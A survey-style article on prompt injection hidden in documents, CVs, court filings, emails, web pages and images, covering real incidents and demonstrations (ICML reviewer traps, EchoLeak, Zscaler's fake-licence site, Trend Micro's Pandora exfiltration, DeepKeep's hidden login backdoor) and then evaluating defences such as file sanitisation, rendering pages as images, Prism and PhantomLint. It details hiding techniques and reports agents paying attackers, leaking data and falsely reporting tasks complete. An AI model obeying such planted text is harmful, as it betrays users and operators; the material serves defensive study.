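In 2026, ICML's organisers used hidden text to catch reviewers who used language models after agreeing not to. For each paper, they picked two phrases at random from a list of 170,000 and added an invisible instruction to the PDF telling a model to include both in its review (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*). The chance of picking any particular pair was less than one in ten billion, so a reviewer was very unlikely to use both phrases by coincidence. The organisers put the probability of wrongly flagging even one review at 0.0001, and a person checked every flagged review.

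They found 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers who had broken the agreement. The conference deleted these reviews and rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because the reviewer their authors had nominated in return for having the paper considered had broken the agreement.

This is the best evidence that text hidden in a PDF affects what commercial AI products write in ordinary use, because the reviewers chose their own chatbots and were not taking part in an experiment. The true number of violations was probably higher, since the method misses anyone who rewrote the model's answer or removed the instruction, and the markers were public knowledge for almost the whole review period.

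In the organisers' tests shortly before the submission deadline, most leading models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time, whereas the texts from real preprints failed. The organisers tested newer models, but their request was also different. Including two harmless phrases doesn't conflict with writing an honest review, so a model has less reason to refuse.

Later in 2026, the NeurIPS conference followed ICML's example and hid prompts in papers to catch reviewers who broke its ban on uploading them to chatbots. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) describes how some reviewers reacted when they noticed the hidden text. Sören Auer, a computer scientist in Hannover, saw it because he converts PDFs to Word documents for reviewing. He at first rejected a paper because he thought its authors had tried to cheat,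 and changed his mind only after finding similar text in a second paper. He also objected that a trap which assumes bad faith damages the trust that reviewing depends on. When reviewers asked about the text, NeurIPS told them not to penalise the papers. Nihar Shah, who led the work at ICML, said researchers there had overwhelmingly supported it.

A detector could make the same mistake as Auer. Finding hidden text in a file doesn't show who put it there, and the person who submitted the file may not know about it.

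### CVs

Job applicants hid text in CVs long before employers used language models. In October 2025 the New York Times reported that some had begun addressing it to chatbots after seeing the trick on TikTok and Reddit. *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (The Star, 2025), a reprint of that article, describes a British recruiter who found one such instruction after changing all the text in a CV to black. The hiring platform Greenhouse estimated that 1% of the CVs it reviewed in the first half of 2025 contained a trick. ManpowerGroup, a large staffing firm, detected hidden text in about 100,000 CVs a year, roughly 10% of those it scanned with AI.

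Some applicants believe that hiding instructions in their CVs worked. One recent graduate got one interview from about 60 applications with an ordinary CV, then six from about 30 after adding hidden instructions, and a medical business hired her. The difference is large, but the two sets of applications went to different employers at different times, and people for whom the trick failed have less reason to talk to a reporter. A recruiter at an e-commerce company, however, said she rejected anyone whose CV had hidden text, which happened almost every week.

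The article also contains the only reported case of an attacker using an image's file data. A candidate hid more than 120 lines of code in the data of a headshot. The article doesn't say which field held the code, how anyone found it, or whether a model read it.

#### How common hidden text is

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) provide the only large count, in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*. They examined 196,682 CVs from hireEZ, a recruitment software company that took part in the research. A program selected text that was tiny, matched its background or left almost no mark on the page, and a language model then judged whether somebody had hidden it deliberately. This method flagged 2,030 CVs, about 1%, as containing deliberately hidden text.

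More than 90% of these contained no instructions. The applicants hid lists of skills, made-up experience or requirements copied from the job advertisement. Zhang and colleagues call all of this prompt injection, but hidden keywords also work on older search software, and applicants were using them in 2019. The researchers' percentages imply that only about 140 of the CVs, or roughly one in 1,400, contained instructions to a model.

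The researchers call their 1% figure a conservative lower bound, but the error could go either way. After checking flagged CVs by hand, they estimated that about 14% were false alarms, such as decorative text or fragments of watermarks. They also checked 100 CVs that both detection methods had passed and found no hidden text. A sample of that size can't rule out a much higher rate. If 3% of the passed CVs contained hidden text, a random sample of 100 would still include no such CVs about one time in 20.

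It is also unclear whether hiding text in CVs is becoming more common. Among CVs processed by hireEZ, the share with hidden text fell from around 1.5% to 1.0% between July 2024 and November 2025. *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* (Kingery, 2026), Duke University's account of the study, reports a sevenfold rise over the same period, but this is in the estimated number of such CVs, which rose because hireEZ was processing many more CVs. In a second set of CVs covering a longer period, the share was 0.6% to 0.8% until 2023, reached about 1.2% in 2024 and fell back to 0.67% in late 2025. Zhang and colleagues suspect that applicants became more cautious as employers started checking.

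The study did not measure whether the hidden text got anybody an interview. The data from hireEZ did not include hiring decisions, and the researchers chose not to test attacks on working systems. Tianlong Chen, one of the researchers, told Kingery that some applicants may have used a template without knowing that it contained hidden text.

### Court filings

In August 2026 a judge in Connecticut found instructions to AI systems in a court filing, written in tiny white type on a white background. Scottish Legal News' *And finally… joke's on you* identifies the judge as Walter Spader Jr. The plaintiff, who was suing the New York Bariatric Group without a lawyer, wanted any AI system that processed the document to side with him. According to Tom's Hardware's *Plaintiff busted trying to use AI prompt injection to win court case*, odd white spaces in the text revealed the instructions. Techdirt's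 *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* (2026) reports that he responded by hiding more instructions.

A judge took away a plaintiff's right to file documents electronically after he hid an AI prompt injection aimed at the court, calling it "serious litigation abuse," according to SC Media's *Man banned from electronic filing after hiding AI prompt injection* (2026). The New York law firm Harris Beach Murtha considers it the first documented case of its kind in the country (*The First Documented Prompt Injection Attack Aimed at a U.S. Court*). The attempt failed because a person noticed it, so it does not show how a court's AI system would have responded.

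Lawyers in Brazil hid text asking for only superficial scrutiny of their court filing, and the court's own AI system flagged it. The lawyers had to pay a fine of about $16,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *Brazilian lawyers busted for attempting to manipulate court's AI with prompt injection*.

### Emails and websites

Authors, applicants and litigants mostly wanted a better assessment of themselves. Criminals have used the same methods to steal money and passwords.

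In October 2026 the email security company Barracuda described a phishing email aimed at both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, explains that it looked like internal correspondence and came from a public-sector domain, which helped it past filters that judge senders by reputation. It had a password-protected attachment for the recipient, with the password in the message. It also contained hidden instructions that could make the assistant describe the email as genuine or urgent when summarizing the inbox, so that a recipient who had ignored the email might open it.

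Barracuda named four common ways of hiding such instructions: HTML comments, text made invisible by style rules, encoded data and zero-width characters. As on web pages, whether the instructions reach the model depends on how the software extracts the text. Barracuda didn't say how widespread the campaign was, and Mascellino reports no victims. In the same research, Barracuda mentioned an invoice email whose hidden text told the assistant to include in its summary a false task to change a supplier's payment details.

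In July 2026, Zscaler, another security company, found two websites that targeted agents browsing the web. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the attackers first raised their sites' search rankings so that agents were more likely to find them. They hid instructions for the agents in text positioned off the screen or in JSON-LD, structured data that describes a page to search engines and that visitors don't see.

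One site posed as the documentation for a Python library and told coding agents that they had to buy a $3 licence key with cryptocurrency to fix an error. The other impersonated DeBank, a cryptocurrency tracking service, and told agents to treat it as the official site.

Zscaler tested whether this could work by sending its own agent to the sites, using 26 different language models. With four of them, including versions of Llama and Gemini, the agent paid for the fake key. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the fake DeBank site to be legitimate when they had no trusted reference to the real one. No model made this mistake when given the real site for comparison.

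The payment test is more informative about agents than most of the other incidents because it used a real attacker's page and the agent spent money. But Zscaler ran it in an isolated environment with an agent it designed. A commercial agent might ask the user before paying, and the article gives no evidence that the attackers received money from an agent in real use.

### Demonstrations and a fixed flaw

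Sean Park of the security company Trend Micro tested documents and images on ChatGPT in 2025. Park reports in *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part III* that ChatGPT could read text formatted as hidden in a Word file and act on it. In one test, such a file made ChatGPT's data analysis feature run code that extracted the document's contents. This worked only because Park had turned on code execution in the settings. Another test used an image that looked blank to a person but contained words that GPT-4o could read.

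Park then used Pandora, an experimental agent that Trend Micro had built with unrestricted code execution and internet access. Pandora ran code in a Word file presented as an actor's CV, and the code sent sensitive data to a server standing in for an attacker's. Following instructions in the code, Pandora then reported that its task was complete.

Somebody has to upload the file in these attacks, and in the Pandora test a specially written user request triggered the code, so Park's description of them as needing no user interaction is only partly right. Pandora also lacked the restrictions a company would normally put on a product, so the test doesn't show how well any company's safeguards work.

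Park reports no response from OpenAI, but ChatGPT may have changed since then. In October 2026, ChatGPT resisted the hidden claim in Li's Word file, although that file contained no commands.

The best-known flaw in a deployed product is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), which researchers at Aim Security disclosed in June 2025. It affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's email and documents. An attacker only had to send an employee an email containing instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, it could retrieve that email along with confidential material. The instructions could then make Copilot put some of that material into the web address of an image, and the employee's browser would send it out when it tried to load the image.

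The employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything, so the attacker didn't need to hide the text. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said no customers had been affected. The Excel flaw that Microsoft fixed in March 2026 could also make Copilot send data out, but that attack started with a workbook instead of an email (see the section on file-reading software).

### Which carriers people use

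The table counts the cases above and, from earlier sections, Trail of Bits' resized images and Howard's algebra quiz. It leaves out flaws in file-reading software and counts a practice such as hiding text in CVs once, however many people do it.

| Carrier | People with something to gain | Conference organisers | Demonstrations and fixed flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text in a document | 4 (preprints, CVs, two court filings) | 2 (ICML, NeurIPS) | 3 (Collu and colleagues, Park's Word files, Howard) |
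| Hidden text or structured data on a web page | 2 (Zscaler's two sites) | 0 | 0 |
| Hidden text in an email | 1 (Barracuda) | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary text in an email | 0 | 0 | 1 (EchoLeak) |
| Data stored in an image file | 1 (the headshot) | 0 | 0 |
| Words in a picture that people can't see | 0 | 0 | 2 (Park's image, Trail of Bits) |
| Polyglot file | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Hidden text is the most common carrier in real use. The difference would be far larger if we counted files instead of cases, because one study involved about 2,000 CVs, while the headshot case involved a single file. Metadata is slightly more common than the table shows, because JSON-LD is a kind of metadata and at least one of Zscaler's sites seems to have used it.

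Attackers have good reasons to prefer hidden text to metadata or polyglot files. Anyone can make text white in a word processor, and social media videos explain how. Text extractors usually pass hidden text to the model, while a photograph's description field reaches it only if another program reads the field first. Polyglot files can get malware past a scanner or into the wrong program, but they don't help someone who only wants a chatbot to praise a CV.

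However, investigators have mostly used methods that can find only hidden text. Lin found the preprints by searching for phrases such a request would probably contain. The British recruiter changed the font colour, Auer converted PDFs to Word, and unexplained white space exposed the plaintiff in Connecticut. Zhang and colleagues' detectors looked for text that a PDF contains but doesn't visibly display. None of these methods would find an instruction in an EXIF field, a document property or the second format of a polyglot. Researchers who study polyglot malware have mainly asked whether it infects computers, not whether an AI system read it.

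Reported incidents are also biased towards attacks that failed. A recruiter who notices white text may tell a reporter, but an applicant whose hidden text worked has good reason to keep quiet, and the employer may never find out.

The recorded cases therefore support the claim that hidden text is common, but they can't show that metadata and polyglot attacks are rare. Running a metadata reader and a polyglot detector over a large set of original CVs, like the one hireEZ holds, would give a first estimate of how common these attacks are. The files would have to be the ones applicants uploaded, because software that removes personal details or converts a CV to another format may also remove its metadata.

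## Cleaning and rebuilding files before the model reads them

Converting uploaded CVs or stripping their metadata would make a count of metadata attacks unreliable, but it would also keep some of those attacks from reaching the model. An organisation can do this deliberately by putting a fixed series of checks between the sender and the model. Much of the official advice on this is older than AI agents. The US National Security Agency (NSA) published inspection and sanitisation guides for Office files in 2010, PDF in 2011, HTML and JPEG in 2012, TIFF in 2017, and PNG and EXIF in 2018. According to the agency's summary, the EXIF guide examines each component of the standard for data that could attack a program, hidden data, and data that reveals too much.

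### Six steps at intake

Suppose the insurer that sorts car damage claims receives two files. One is a customer's photograph of a dented door, with a date, a location and a description in its metadata. The other is a repair company's PowerPoint proposal, with speaker notes, a hidden slide of last year's prices, alt text on a chart, and a text box outside the edge of one slide. The table shows six steps the insurer could apply to both files.

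| Step | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Accept few formats | File types the insurer never needs | Anything hidden in an accepted format |
| Check the type by parsing the whole file | Renamed files and many damaged ones | Polyglots that are also valid in an accepted format |
| Open the file in an isolated process | Most of the harm from a parser bug | Hostile text, which passes through unchanged |
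| Remove metadata and active content | Description fields, document properties, scripts, macros | Hidden text in the body, words in a picture |
| Rebuild the file from permitted parts | Second formats and leftover data | Misleading text inside the permitted parts |
| Pass on only named fields, marked with their origin | Fields nobody asked for, confusion about who wrote what | A hostile sentence in a free-text field |

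#### Accepting and checking the file

OWASP's *File Upload Cheat Sheet*, advice for web developers from a security nonprofit, recommends listing the file types an application needs and refusing all others. The insurer might accept JPEG photographs and ordinary PowerPoint files. It would then refuse SVG drawings, which can hold scripts, and macro-enabled PowerPoint files, which are a separate type. OWASP also advises against accepting ZIP archives, because they can contain any type of file. PowerPoint files are themselves ZIP archives, so the insurer can't follow that advice fully. But it can apply its size limit to the unpacked contents, as OWASP suggests, and refuse any parts it doesn't expect.

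The sender chooses a file's extension and declared type, and OWASP warns that a signature check is easy to bypass. Parsing the whole file gives better evidence of its format. A web page renamed as a photograph won't decode as a JPEG. However, a polyglot that is both a valid JPEG and a PHP program will decode, so full parsing can show that a file is a photograph but can't rule out that it is also something else.

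OWASP also recommends giving each upload a random name, which keeps the sender's words out of folder listings. If the new name has an extension that matches the type the parser confirmed, later programs are more likely to open the file as that type.

#### Opening it in isolation

Fully parsing a malicious file exposes the parser to attack, so the type check and every later step that opens the file should run in an isolated process, often called a sandbox. NSA guidance on Adobe Reader recommends sandboxing and access controls for PDFs. Federal News Network's *How to button up a cybersecurity risk on every computer* explains that the operating system restricts the process that opens the document, so that process can't reach others without the user's permission.

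An automatic intake system has no user to ask, so it needs tighter restrictions. Docling's flaws suggest that the conversion process would be safer without access to passwords, other customers' files or the network. The operating system, rather than the converter, should enforce the limits on time and memory.

Isolation does not protect the model from hostile text. A parser that works correctly will pass a hostile sentence out of the sandbox with the rest of the document.

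#### Removing metadata and active content

The intake software has to apply the EXIF orientation field to the photograph's pixels before deleting the EXIF block, or the model may receive the image sideways. Deleting the whole block is safer than searching it for suspicious wording, because deletion removes any instructions in the block, whatever language they are in.

The software would remove the presentation's document properties, comments, macros and links to external content. It would keep the speaker notes, the hidden slide and the text box outside the slide because they are part of the content.

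For PDFs, the NSA paper *Redaction of PDF Files Using Adobe Acrobat Professional X* describes a single Acrobat command that removes hidden content, including metadata, attached files, scripts, hidden layers and stored form data. The agency wanted to stop officials from leaking secrets in documents they released, but an organisation can clean incoming files the same way. Converting a Word document to PDF does not automatically remove all of its sensitive metadata, according to an NSA warning quoted by the Federation of American Scientists.

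#### Rebuilding from permitted parts

Removing unwanted parts of a file requires a list of what to delete, and the list may be incomplete. Content disarm and reconstruction avoids this problem by starting with an empty file and copying in only the permitted parts.

Koch and colleagues, the Oak Ridge team that surveyed polyglots, built ImSan, a simple tool of this kind for images. It loads the picture with Pillow, a common image library, and writes it to a new file without the metadata, anything stored in a comment area, or any data before or after the picture. The team ran ImSan on 392 image polyglots chosen at random from its artificial set and checked each result by hand. ImSan disarmed all of them, though its true failure rate could still be just under 1%.

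Koch and colleagues advise running ImSan in isolation, because Pillow must parse the malicious file first and had two publicly recorded flaws in 2022. They didn't test commercial tools or polyglots that aren't images. They recommend rebuilding every format a tool can handle reliably, and using a polyglot detector for the others.

OWASP goes further and says that rewriting an image "destroys any kind of malicious content injected in an image". This is reasonable for malicious code, but rewriting leaves words visible in the picture intact. If the customer had photographed the door next to a note addressed to the insurer's AI system, the rebuilt photograph would still show the note.

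Rebuilding the presentation is harder, because the permitted parts include text. Li argues that content disarm tools would let through the misleading documents in the Office tests, because the tools look for malformed or active content, and the documents were valid and contained no malware. The security company OPSWAT, though, documents settings that remove comments, revisions, metadata and hidden text. Such a setting might have removed Li's false certification claim, which was in hidden text. It would not have corrected the budget total, because both the stored number and its display format are legitimate parts of a spreadsheet.

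#### Passing on named fields

The insurer may need to know when and where the customer took the photograph. A small program can read the date and coordinates from the original file and send them to the agent separately, labelled as EXIF data. It should first check that both values are in a valid format. Neither format has room for a sentence, so the values can't contain an instruction. They may still be false, and the label lets the agent report them as unverified.

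Free text doesn't allow such a check. If the insurer wants the speaker notes, it can pass them on labeled as text that does not appear on the slides. The agent can then tell a colleague that a price came from the notes. But the notes could contain a command, and a label doesn't guarantee that the model will ignore it.

### Drawing the page as an image

All six steps can leave text in the presentation that is not visible on the slides. Two other methods try to give the model what a person would see. One renders each page as an image. The other, Li's Prism, uses the format's rules to work out what Word, Excel or PowerPoint would display.

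A picture of a page contains only what the renderer drew, so speaker notes, hidden slides, alt text and objects outside the slide disappear even if the developer didn't list them for removal. Tricks that make a PDF's text layer differ from its visible page also fail, because the model reads the drawn shapes.

Converting pages to pictures provides this protection only if the model doesn't also receive the text layer. OpenAI and Anthropic send both, and the Gemini chat appeared to switch to text for long PDFs, so a company that wants this protection would have to render the pages itself and send only the pictures. Its renderer would also have to display files the same way as the application people use. Li compared LibreOffice with Apple's Quick Look and found that one of them misread the number format in the budget.

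Rendering is also slow. Li estimates that extracting a document's text costs roughly a hundredth as much as rendering it and having a vision model read the result.

Text that people overlook can survive when a file is converted to a picture. White letters on an identical white background disappear, but letters a shade darker still change the pixels. *Visual prompt injection vulnerability bypasses AI guardrails* (Davison, 2026) describes a test by the security company DeepKeep in which a developer asked a model to add a basic information page to a website. An image in the project's public repository held nearly invisible instructions, and the model silently added a login system with administrator credentials. DeepKeep reported that two OpenAI and two Anthropic models were susceptible, but Davison gives no success rates, and DeepKeep has a commercial interest in the problem.

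#### Visible commands in pictures

Rendering might still help with commands that remain visible, if models are less inclined to obey words in a picture. Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) first tested this with harmless instructions in *Render Before Reading*. They gave six models two conflicting requests, one as text and one in an image, such as writing about a cat or a dog. The models followed the text 2 to 300 times as often as the image, although they almost always followed an image when it contained the only instructions. The researchers suggest this is because developers teach models to follow instructions mainly with text, and use images mostly as things to describe.

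The Pictionary defence converts untrusted text, such as an email or a tool's output, into an image of black text on a white background, and leaves the user's request as text. If an extractor has already returned a hidden white paragraph from a PDF, Pictionary would draw it in black with everything else, so the model would still receive text that a person viewing the file wouldn't see. The defence weakens an injected command but doesn't remove it, and it wouldn't correct a false price.

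Seven paid experts spent a total of 144 hours attacking the defence, and the researchers also used two automated attack methods. In simulated banking tasks, they counted a case as a success if any of these attacks worked. Drawing the text as an image reduced the attack success rate from 97.6% to 9.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 83.3% to 31.0% for GPT-5.4 mini, but only from 100% to 97.8% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 already resisted most attacks in text, and their rates fell by less than three percentage points.

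These results don't contradict DeepKeep's. Zhang and colleagues compared the same content presented as text and as an image, and they state that Pictionary offers no protection when the attacker's content is already an image.

*What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, November 2026) examined which kinds of command still work after rendering. The researchers inserted one of three commands into 191 question-answering sources, including research papers. The commands were to append a marker to the answer, to put the marker and answer in a set format, or to replace the answer with a fixed phrase. Each model received the same source as text and as page images. The table shows how often each model obeyed, in percent, with text before the arrow and images after it. The averages are simple means of the six models.

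| Model | Append | Format | Replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.78 → 5.01 | 71.72 → 11.35 | 98.73 → 77.96 |
| GPT-5-nano | 77.95 → 0.00 | 72.12 → 0.00 | 29.53 → 1.12 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2.46 → 0.00 | 5.11 → 0.00 | 0.93 → 0.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 93.97 → 47.27 | 97.85 → 59.79 | 30.57 → 0.24 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 65.10 → 4.48 | 61.63 → 1.92 | 0.24 → 0.00 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 64.87 → 0.61 | 89.26 → 6.69 | 3.60 → 0.00 |
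| Average | 63.02 → 9.56 | 66.28 → 13.29 | 27.27 → 13.22 |

Rendering lowered the average for every command, but Qwen3-VL-8B still replaced its answer in 77.96% of image trials, while the other five models almost never did. A company that tested Qwen with only the append command would have concluded that rendering had nearly solved the problem.

Some of the protection also disappeared when the attacker could choose between several wordings. With up to eight attempts, the difference between text and images for Qwen's append command shrank from 37.37 percentage points to 3.33. This test put the commands on a separate page, which also made Qwen more likely to obey them in images. GPT-5-nano remained more resistant to commands in images throughout.

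The renderer's settings also matter. With Qwen, larger type or a wider image raised the success of the replacement command by more than 25 points. Sharper pages may help a model detect that a PDF's text layer is wrong, but here they made the hostile command easier to follow. Coarse images made Qwen follow the command less often but also made its ordinary answers worse.

Poor legibility doesn't explain all the failed attacks. Gemini could transcribe more than 90% of the append and format commands in the images but followed far fewer. When the user gave it permission to carry out any instructions on the page, Gemini did so every time.

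Turning the page image back into text undoes much of the benefit. On a smaller set of append and format attacks, Qwen followed 1.11% of the commands when given page images, but 41.80% when given text extracted from those images by optical character recognition (OCR). OCR would still leave out any paragraph that the renderer hadn't drawn.

#### What rendering costs the user

Most models answered simple questions about as well from page images as from text. When Liu and colleagues asked questions that required two separate pieces of evidence, Qwen's score fell from 59.22 to 36.71 out of 100. GPT-5-nano lost about a tenth of its score, and three of the other models lost nothing.

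Copying text exactly from an image is harder. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, agents tried to fix problems in real software while receiving every tool's output as an image. Kimi K2.6 still solved 65 of 100 tasks, but GPT-5.4 mini fell from 66 to 56 and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 66 to 57. One misread character can make a code change fail, and in a company's payment system it could change an account number without producing an error message.

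Zhang and colleagues measured an agent's total cost, which never more than doubled. Most of it went on instructions and tool descriptions that stayed as text. Li's factor of a hundred is much larger because it compares only the cost of rendering and reading one document with the cost of extracting its text.

Developers who train models to work from screenshots may unintentionally weaken this protection. After Zhang and colleagues trained three models on harmless instructions shown in images, attacks through images succeeded 13 to 19 percentage points more often.

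### Prism and the rules of Office files

Prism can keep Office content as text. Its main part, the static interpreter, collects the text from a file, removes what the default view hides, applies number formats to what remains, and puts the pieces in order. For example, it removes white text on a white page but keeps it on a coloured one. In Li's test files, it returned the budget as 1,000, dropped the false certification and recovered the pump's pressure limit from the footer.

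The same file can look different in different programs. Suppose a Word document reads "the contract is valid" and has a floating text box containing "not". One program may show the box between the last two words, while another may not. For such cases, Prism renders the document with LibreOffice and Quick Look, has a vision model transcribe both images, and compares the transcripts. If they disagree, it reports the ambiguity instead of choosing one version.

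The static interpreter takes about 0.5 milliseconds per document, compared with 63 for MarkItDown. Rendering takes about 12 seconds. In Li's sample of public files, about 4% of spreadsheets, 21% of Word documents and 99% of presentations contained features that would require rendering. At those rates, processing 1,000 spreadsheets one after another would take about eight minutes, and 1,000 presentations more than three hours. The repair company's proposal would almost certainly need to be rendered.

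The static interpreter recovered the human view in all 28 of Li's additional documents. When converted with MarkItDown, these documents had misled three models every time, but with Prism's text, none of the models' 84 answers gave the false reading. Li wrote the documents to vary four mechanisms that the interpreter already handled, so the results show that it doesn't depend on particular words, but not how well it would handle a new mechanism.

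Li tested the rendering part on 26 presentation slide layouts. It recovered the correct reading order for all 14 layouts that had only one sensible order, including eight attacks. The two programs gave different results for one layout, in which one box completely covered another, and Prism flagged it.

Li acknowledges several gaps:

- Type half a point high got past the static interpreter. It also got past a version of the rendering part that read a PDF's text layer, and Li has not yet tested the picture-based version on such text.
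- Text the same colour as a background image may also get through.
- In Word, the interpreter groups text boxes into lines when their heights differ by less than about six points, so an attacker could use a slightly larger difference.
- The interpreter doesn't yet cover chart text or printed headers in Excel, or the contents of slides.
- Visible words on a page might influence the vision model that transcribes it.

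Prism might also fail to correct the outdated formula results in the study of evidence forks. None of the steps Li describes recalculates formulas, so Prism could return the old number.

Prism also leaves visible commands in the text, where models are more likely to follow them than in a picture. It suits a company worried about false figures in spreadsheets, while Pictionary suits one that is worried about commands in emails and can tolerate an occasional misread character.

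### What cleaning destroys

After cleaning, the insurer can no longer tell from the photograph whether the customer took it on the day of the accident, or where. If the photograph carried a signed provenance record, rewriting the file removes that too. Edwards (2025), in *NSA, International Partners Issue Guidance on Content Credentials*, reported on guidance about these records from the NSA, which has also published guides to sanitising image files. The insurer can clean the file and still use the record by checking it first and passing on the result as a named field. Digital signatures need the same treatment, because a rebuilt file no longer matches the signed version.

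Deleting the presentation's alt text causes the same problems as deleting it from a web page, so employees who use screen readers need access to the original.

Speaker notes are the most common loss. Li found them in 71% of the presentations in the sample, so refusing every file that contains them would block most ordinary presentations. Prism leaves them out because a slide show doesn't display them. If the repair company put its argument in the notes and a manager asks for a summary of it, the agent will return a few headings and may not explain why. A lawyer who asks what the other side altered in a contract has the same problem when comments and tracked changes are left out.

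A cleaner can't tell from the file alone which metadata fields the user needs. It is safer to remove them by default and let the user request a particular field, which the agent then receives with its label. An insurer, for example, should also record which fields it removed, so that an employee can tell whether a photograph never had a location or lost it at intake.

### Agents that can reopen the original

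Cleaning protects the agent only while it works from the cleaned copy. Suppose the insurer saves the cleaned photograph next to the original in a folder that the agent can read. When an employee asks for the date, the agent finds none in the cleaned file, so it runs a metadata reader on the original. The reader prints the description field along with the date.

The agent may still be able to reach the original file elsewhere. An agent with access to email can download the attachment again, and one with a browser can follow a link to the sender's copy. A retrieval store may hold text extracted before the company introduced cleaning. Li assumes that all information from the document passes through Prism before it reaches the model, which is no longer true if even one tool opens the original.

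The insurer could store the originals under an account that the agent can't use and give the agent only rebuilt copies. The email tool would have to return those copies too, and the insurer would have to rebuild its retrieval store from cleaned files. A request for the date would then go to the small program that reads named fields, which returns only the date.

A coding agent that receives only extracted text can't unpack an Office file to catch an extractor's mistake, as Claude Code and Antigravity often did in Li's tests. Because coding agents choose their own tools, Li recommends a different mode of Prism for them. It compares the extracted text with the reconstructed view and reports the differences without restricting access to the file. This mode flagged five of 193 harmless documents from a software project's test collection, and several of those five did contain text that a person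 wouldn't see.

However, a warning doesn't remove anything, so the agent can still read a command in the original. The checking mode can also miss differences that the stricter mode would correct. For example, it ignores changes in the order of whole lines because harmless presentations often have them, so it would let through some slides that reverse the parties to a contract. If an agent needs the original, the operator can limit what the agent does after reading it. Saxton's system did this by blocking commands and outgoing messages once the agent had read an untrusted page.

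## Detecting files whose contents disagree

Cleaning every file removes speaker notes, tracked changes and dates from honest senders' files, along with any hostile text. An organisation can also try to detect the few files that need cleaning. For example, a supplier's PDF contract might contain an instruction to AI systems in white text on a white page. Three kinds of detector could find this instruction, each using different evidence.

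| Detector | Evidence | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | The wording of the extracted text | Whether a person can see the words on the page |
| Structure scanner | The colours, positions, layers and fonts recorded in the file | Whether the hidden material could do harm |
| Page comparison | Differences between the drawn page and the extracted text | Whether anyone intended the difference |

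A text classifier, usually a small model, scores how much a passage resembles a prompt injection. It runs after an extractor has converted the file to plain text. If a contract contains an instruction hidden in white text, the conversion discards the colour, which was the only sign that the instruction was hidden. Murray (2025) points out in *PhantomLint* that text alone therefore can't distinguish a hidden instruction from a visible one. A classifier could flag Murray's own paper because it visibly prints several real injections as examples.

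The other two detectors need the original file, so a system has to run them before discarding it. None of the three checks for a second file format. Detecting one requires a polyglot detector such as PolyConv.

### Text classifiers

Developers can add a classifier without changing the agent or its model, but benchmark scores are a poor guide to which one to choose. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) compared fifteen classifiers, each set to flag 1% of harmless text. One of them, PIGuard, caught 95.1% of the injections in BIPIA, a benchmark built from emails, tables and answers about code, but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo, which simulates the output of an agent's tools. PIGuard's training data included 1,116 BIPIA inputs, though not the attacks used in the test.

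At its default threshold, PIGuard also flagged 29.5% of AgentDojo's harmless tool outputs, including a message confirming a password change. An agent reads several outputs per task, so 59.8% of harmless tasks had at least one false alarm. Liu counts these tasks as blocked, because the system would either drop the output or stop and ask a person.

A classifier from Horizon-Labs did much better, catching 82.2% of AgentDojo's injections and all of those in a second agent benchmark, with almost no false alarms. Its training data resembled tool outputs, but Liu found no attacks from either benchmark in the parts of that data that contained injections. Even this classifier caught only 37.7% of BIPIA's injections. All the attacks were fixed in advance, and an attacker who targeted a particular classifier would probably evade it more often.

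*Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) found that three released classifiers respond to harmful wording rather than to an instruction's place in a document, and rate the attacks they miss as almost certainly safe. False alarms are also hard to eliminate. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) reports that earlier work had not solved them for harmless prompts about security.

### Comparing the page with the text

PhantomLint, Murray's open-source tool for PDFs and web pages, combines a check of the wording with a check of the page:

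1. It divides the document into small blocks of text.
2. It compares each block with ten phrases typical of hidden prompts, using embeddings so that it can also match similar wording.
3. If a block looks suspicious, it draws the smallest area of the page that contains the block and reads the picture with OCR.
4. It reports suspicious words that are in the extracted text but not in the picture.

The small area matters because a comparison of whole pages could match hidden words with a visible copy elsewhere on the page and miss the hidden text. OCR can also read off-white letters on a white background that a person would miss, so PhantomLint blurs low-contrast areas before running OCR.

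This method doesn't depend on how somebody hid the text. Murray tested it on 3,402 documents.

| Documents | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic PDFs and web pages, covering nine ways of hiding text | 26 | Found the hidden prompt in all 26 |
| Papers accepted by the ICML conference in 2025 | 3,257 | Three alarms, all false |
| Real documents containing prompts | 119 | Found all 113 hidden prompts and raised no alarm for the six visible ones |

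Three false alarms in 3,257 papers is a rate of 0.092%, but with so few alarms the true rate could be nearly three times as high. Two of the alarms came from OCR errors near non-English letters, and the third came from a passage deliberately set in very small type.

The perfect result on real documents is weaker evidence than it looks, because Murray found most of them by searching Google for common injection phrases, some of which are also on PhantomLint's list. A prompt with unusual wording would have been harder for Murray to find and for PhantomLint to flag. PhantomLint found no hidden prompts in the ICML papers, although the organisers had reported some in accepted papers. It is unclear whether the authors had removed them or the tool missed them.

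PhantomLint took an average of 68 seconds per ICML paper on a 2021 laptop, or about 62 hours for the whole set. That speed is acceptable for a conference screening submissions but probably too slow for checking a PDF that someone attaches to a chat.

### A perfect score that failed inspection

Thienpreecha and Subramanian built CrackedPDFs to test whether a file's structure helps reveal hidden instructions. It contains 29,322 one-page PDFs generated from 4,983 base documents, and 9,774 of the PDFs contain a hidden instruction. The harmless files include matched copies of the altered documents, which makes it harder for a detector to succeed by recognising a template. The researchers also kept all versions of each document together in either the training set or the test set.

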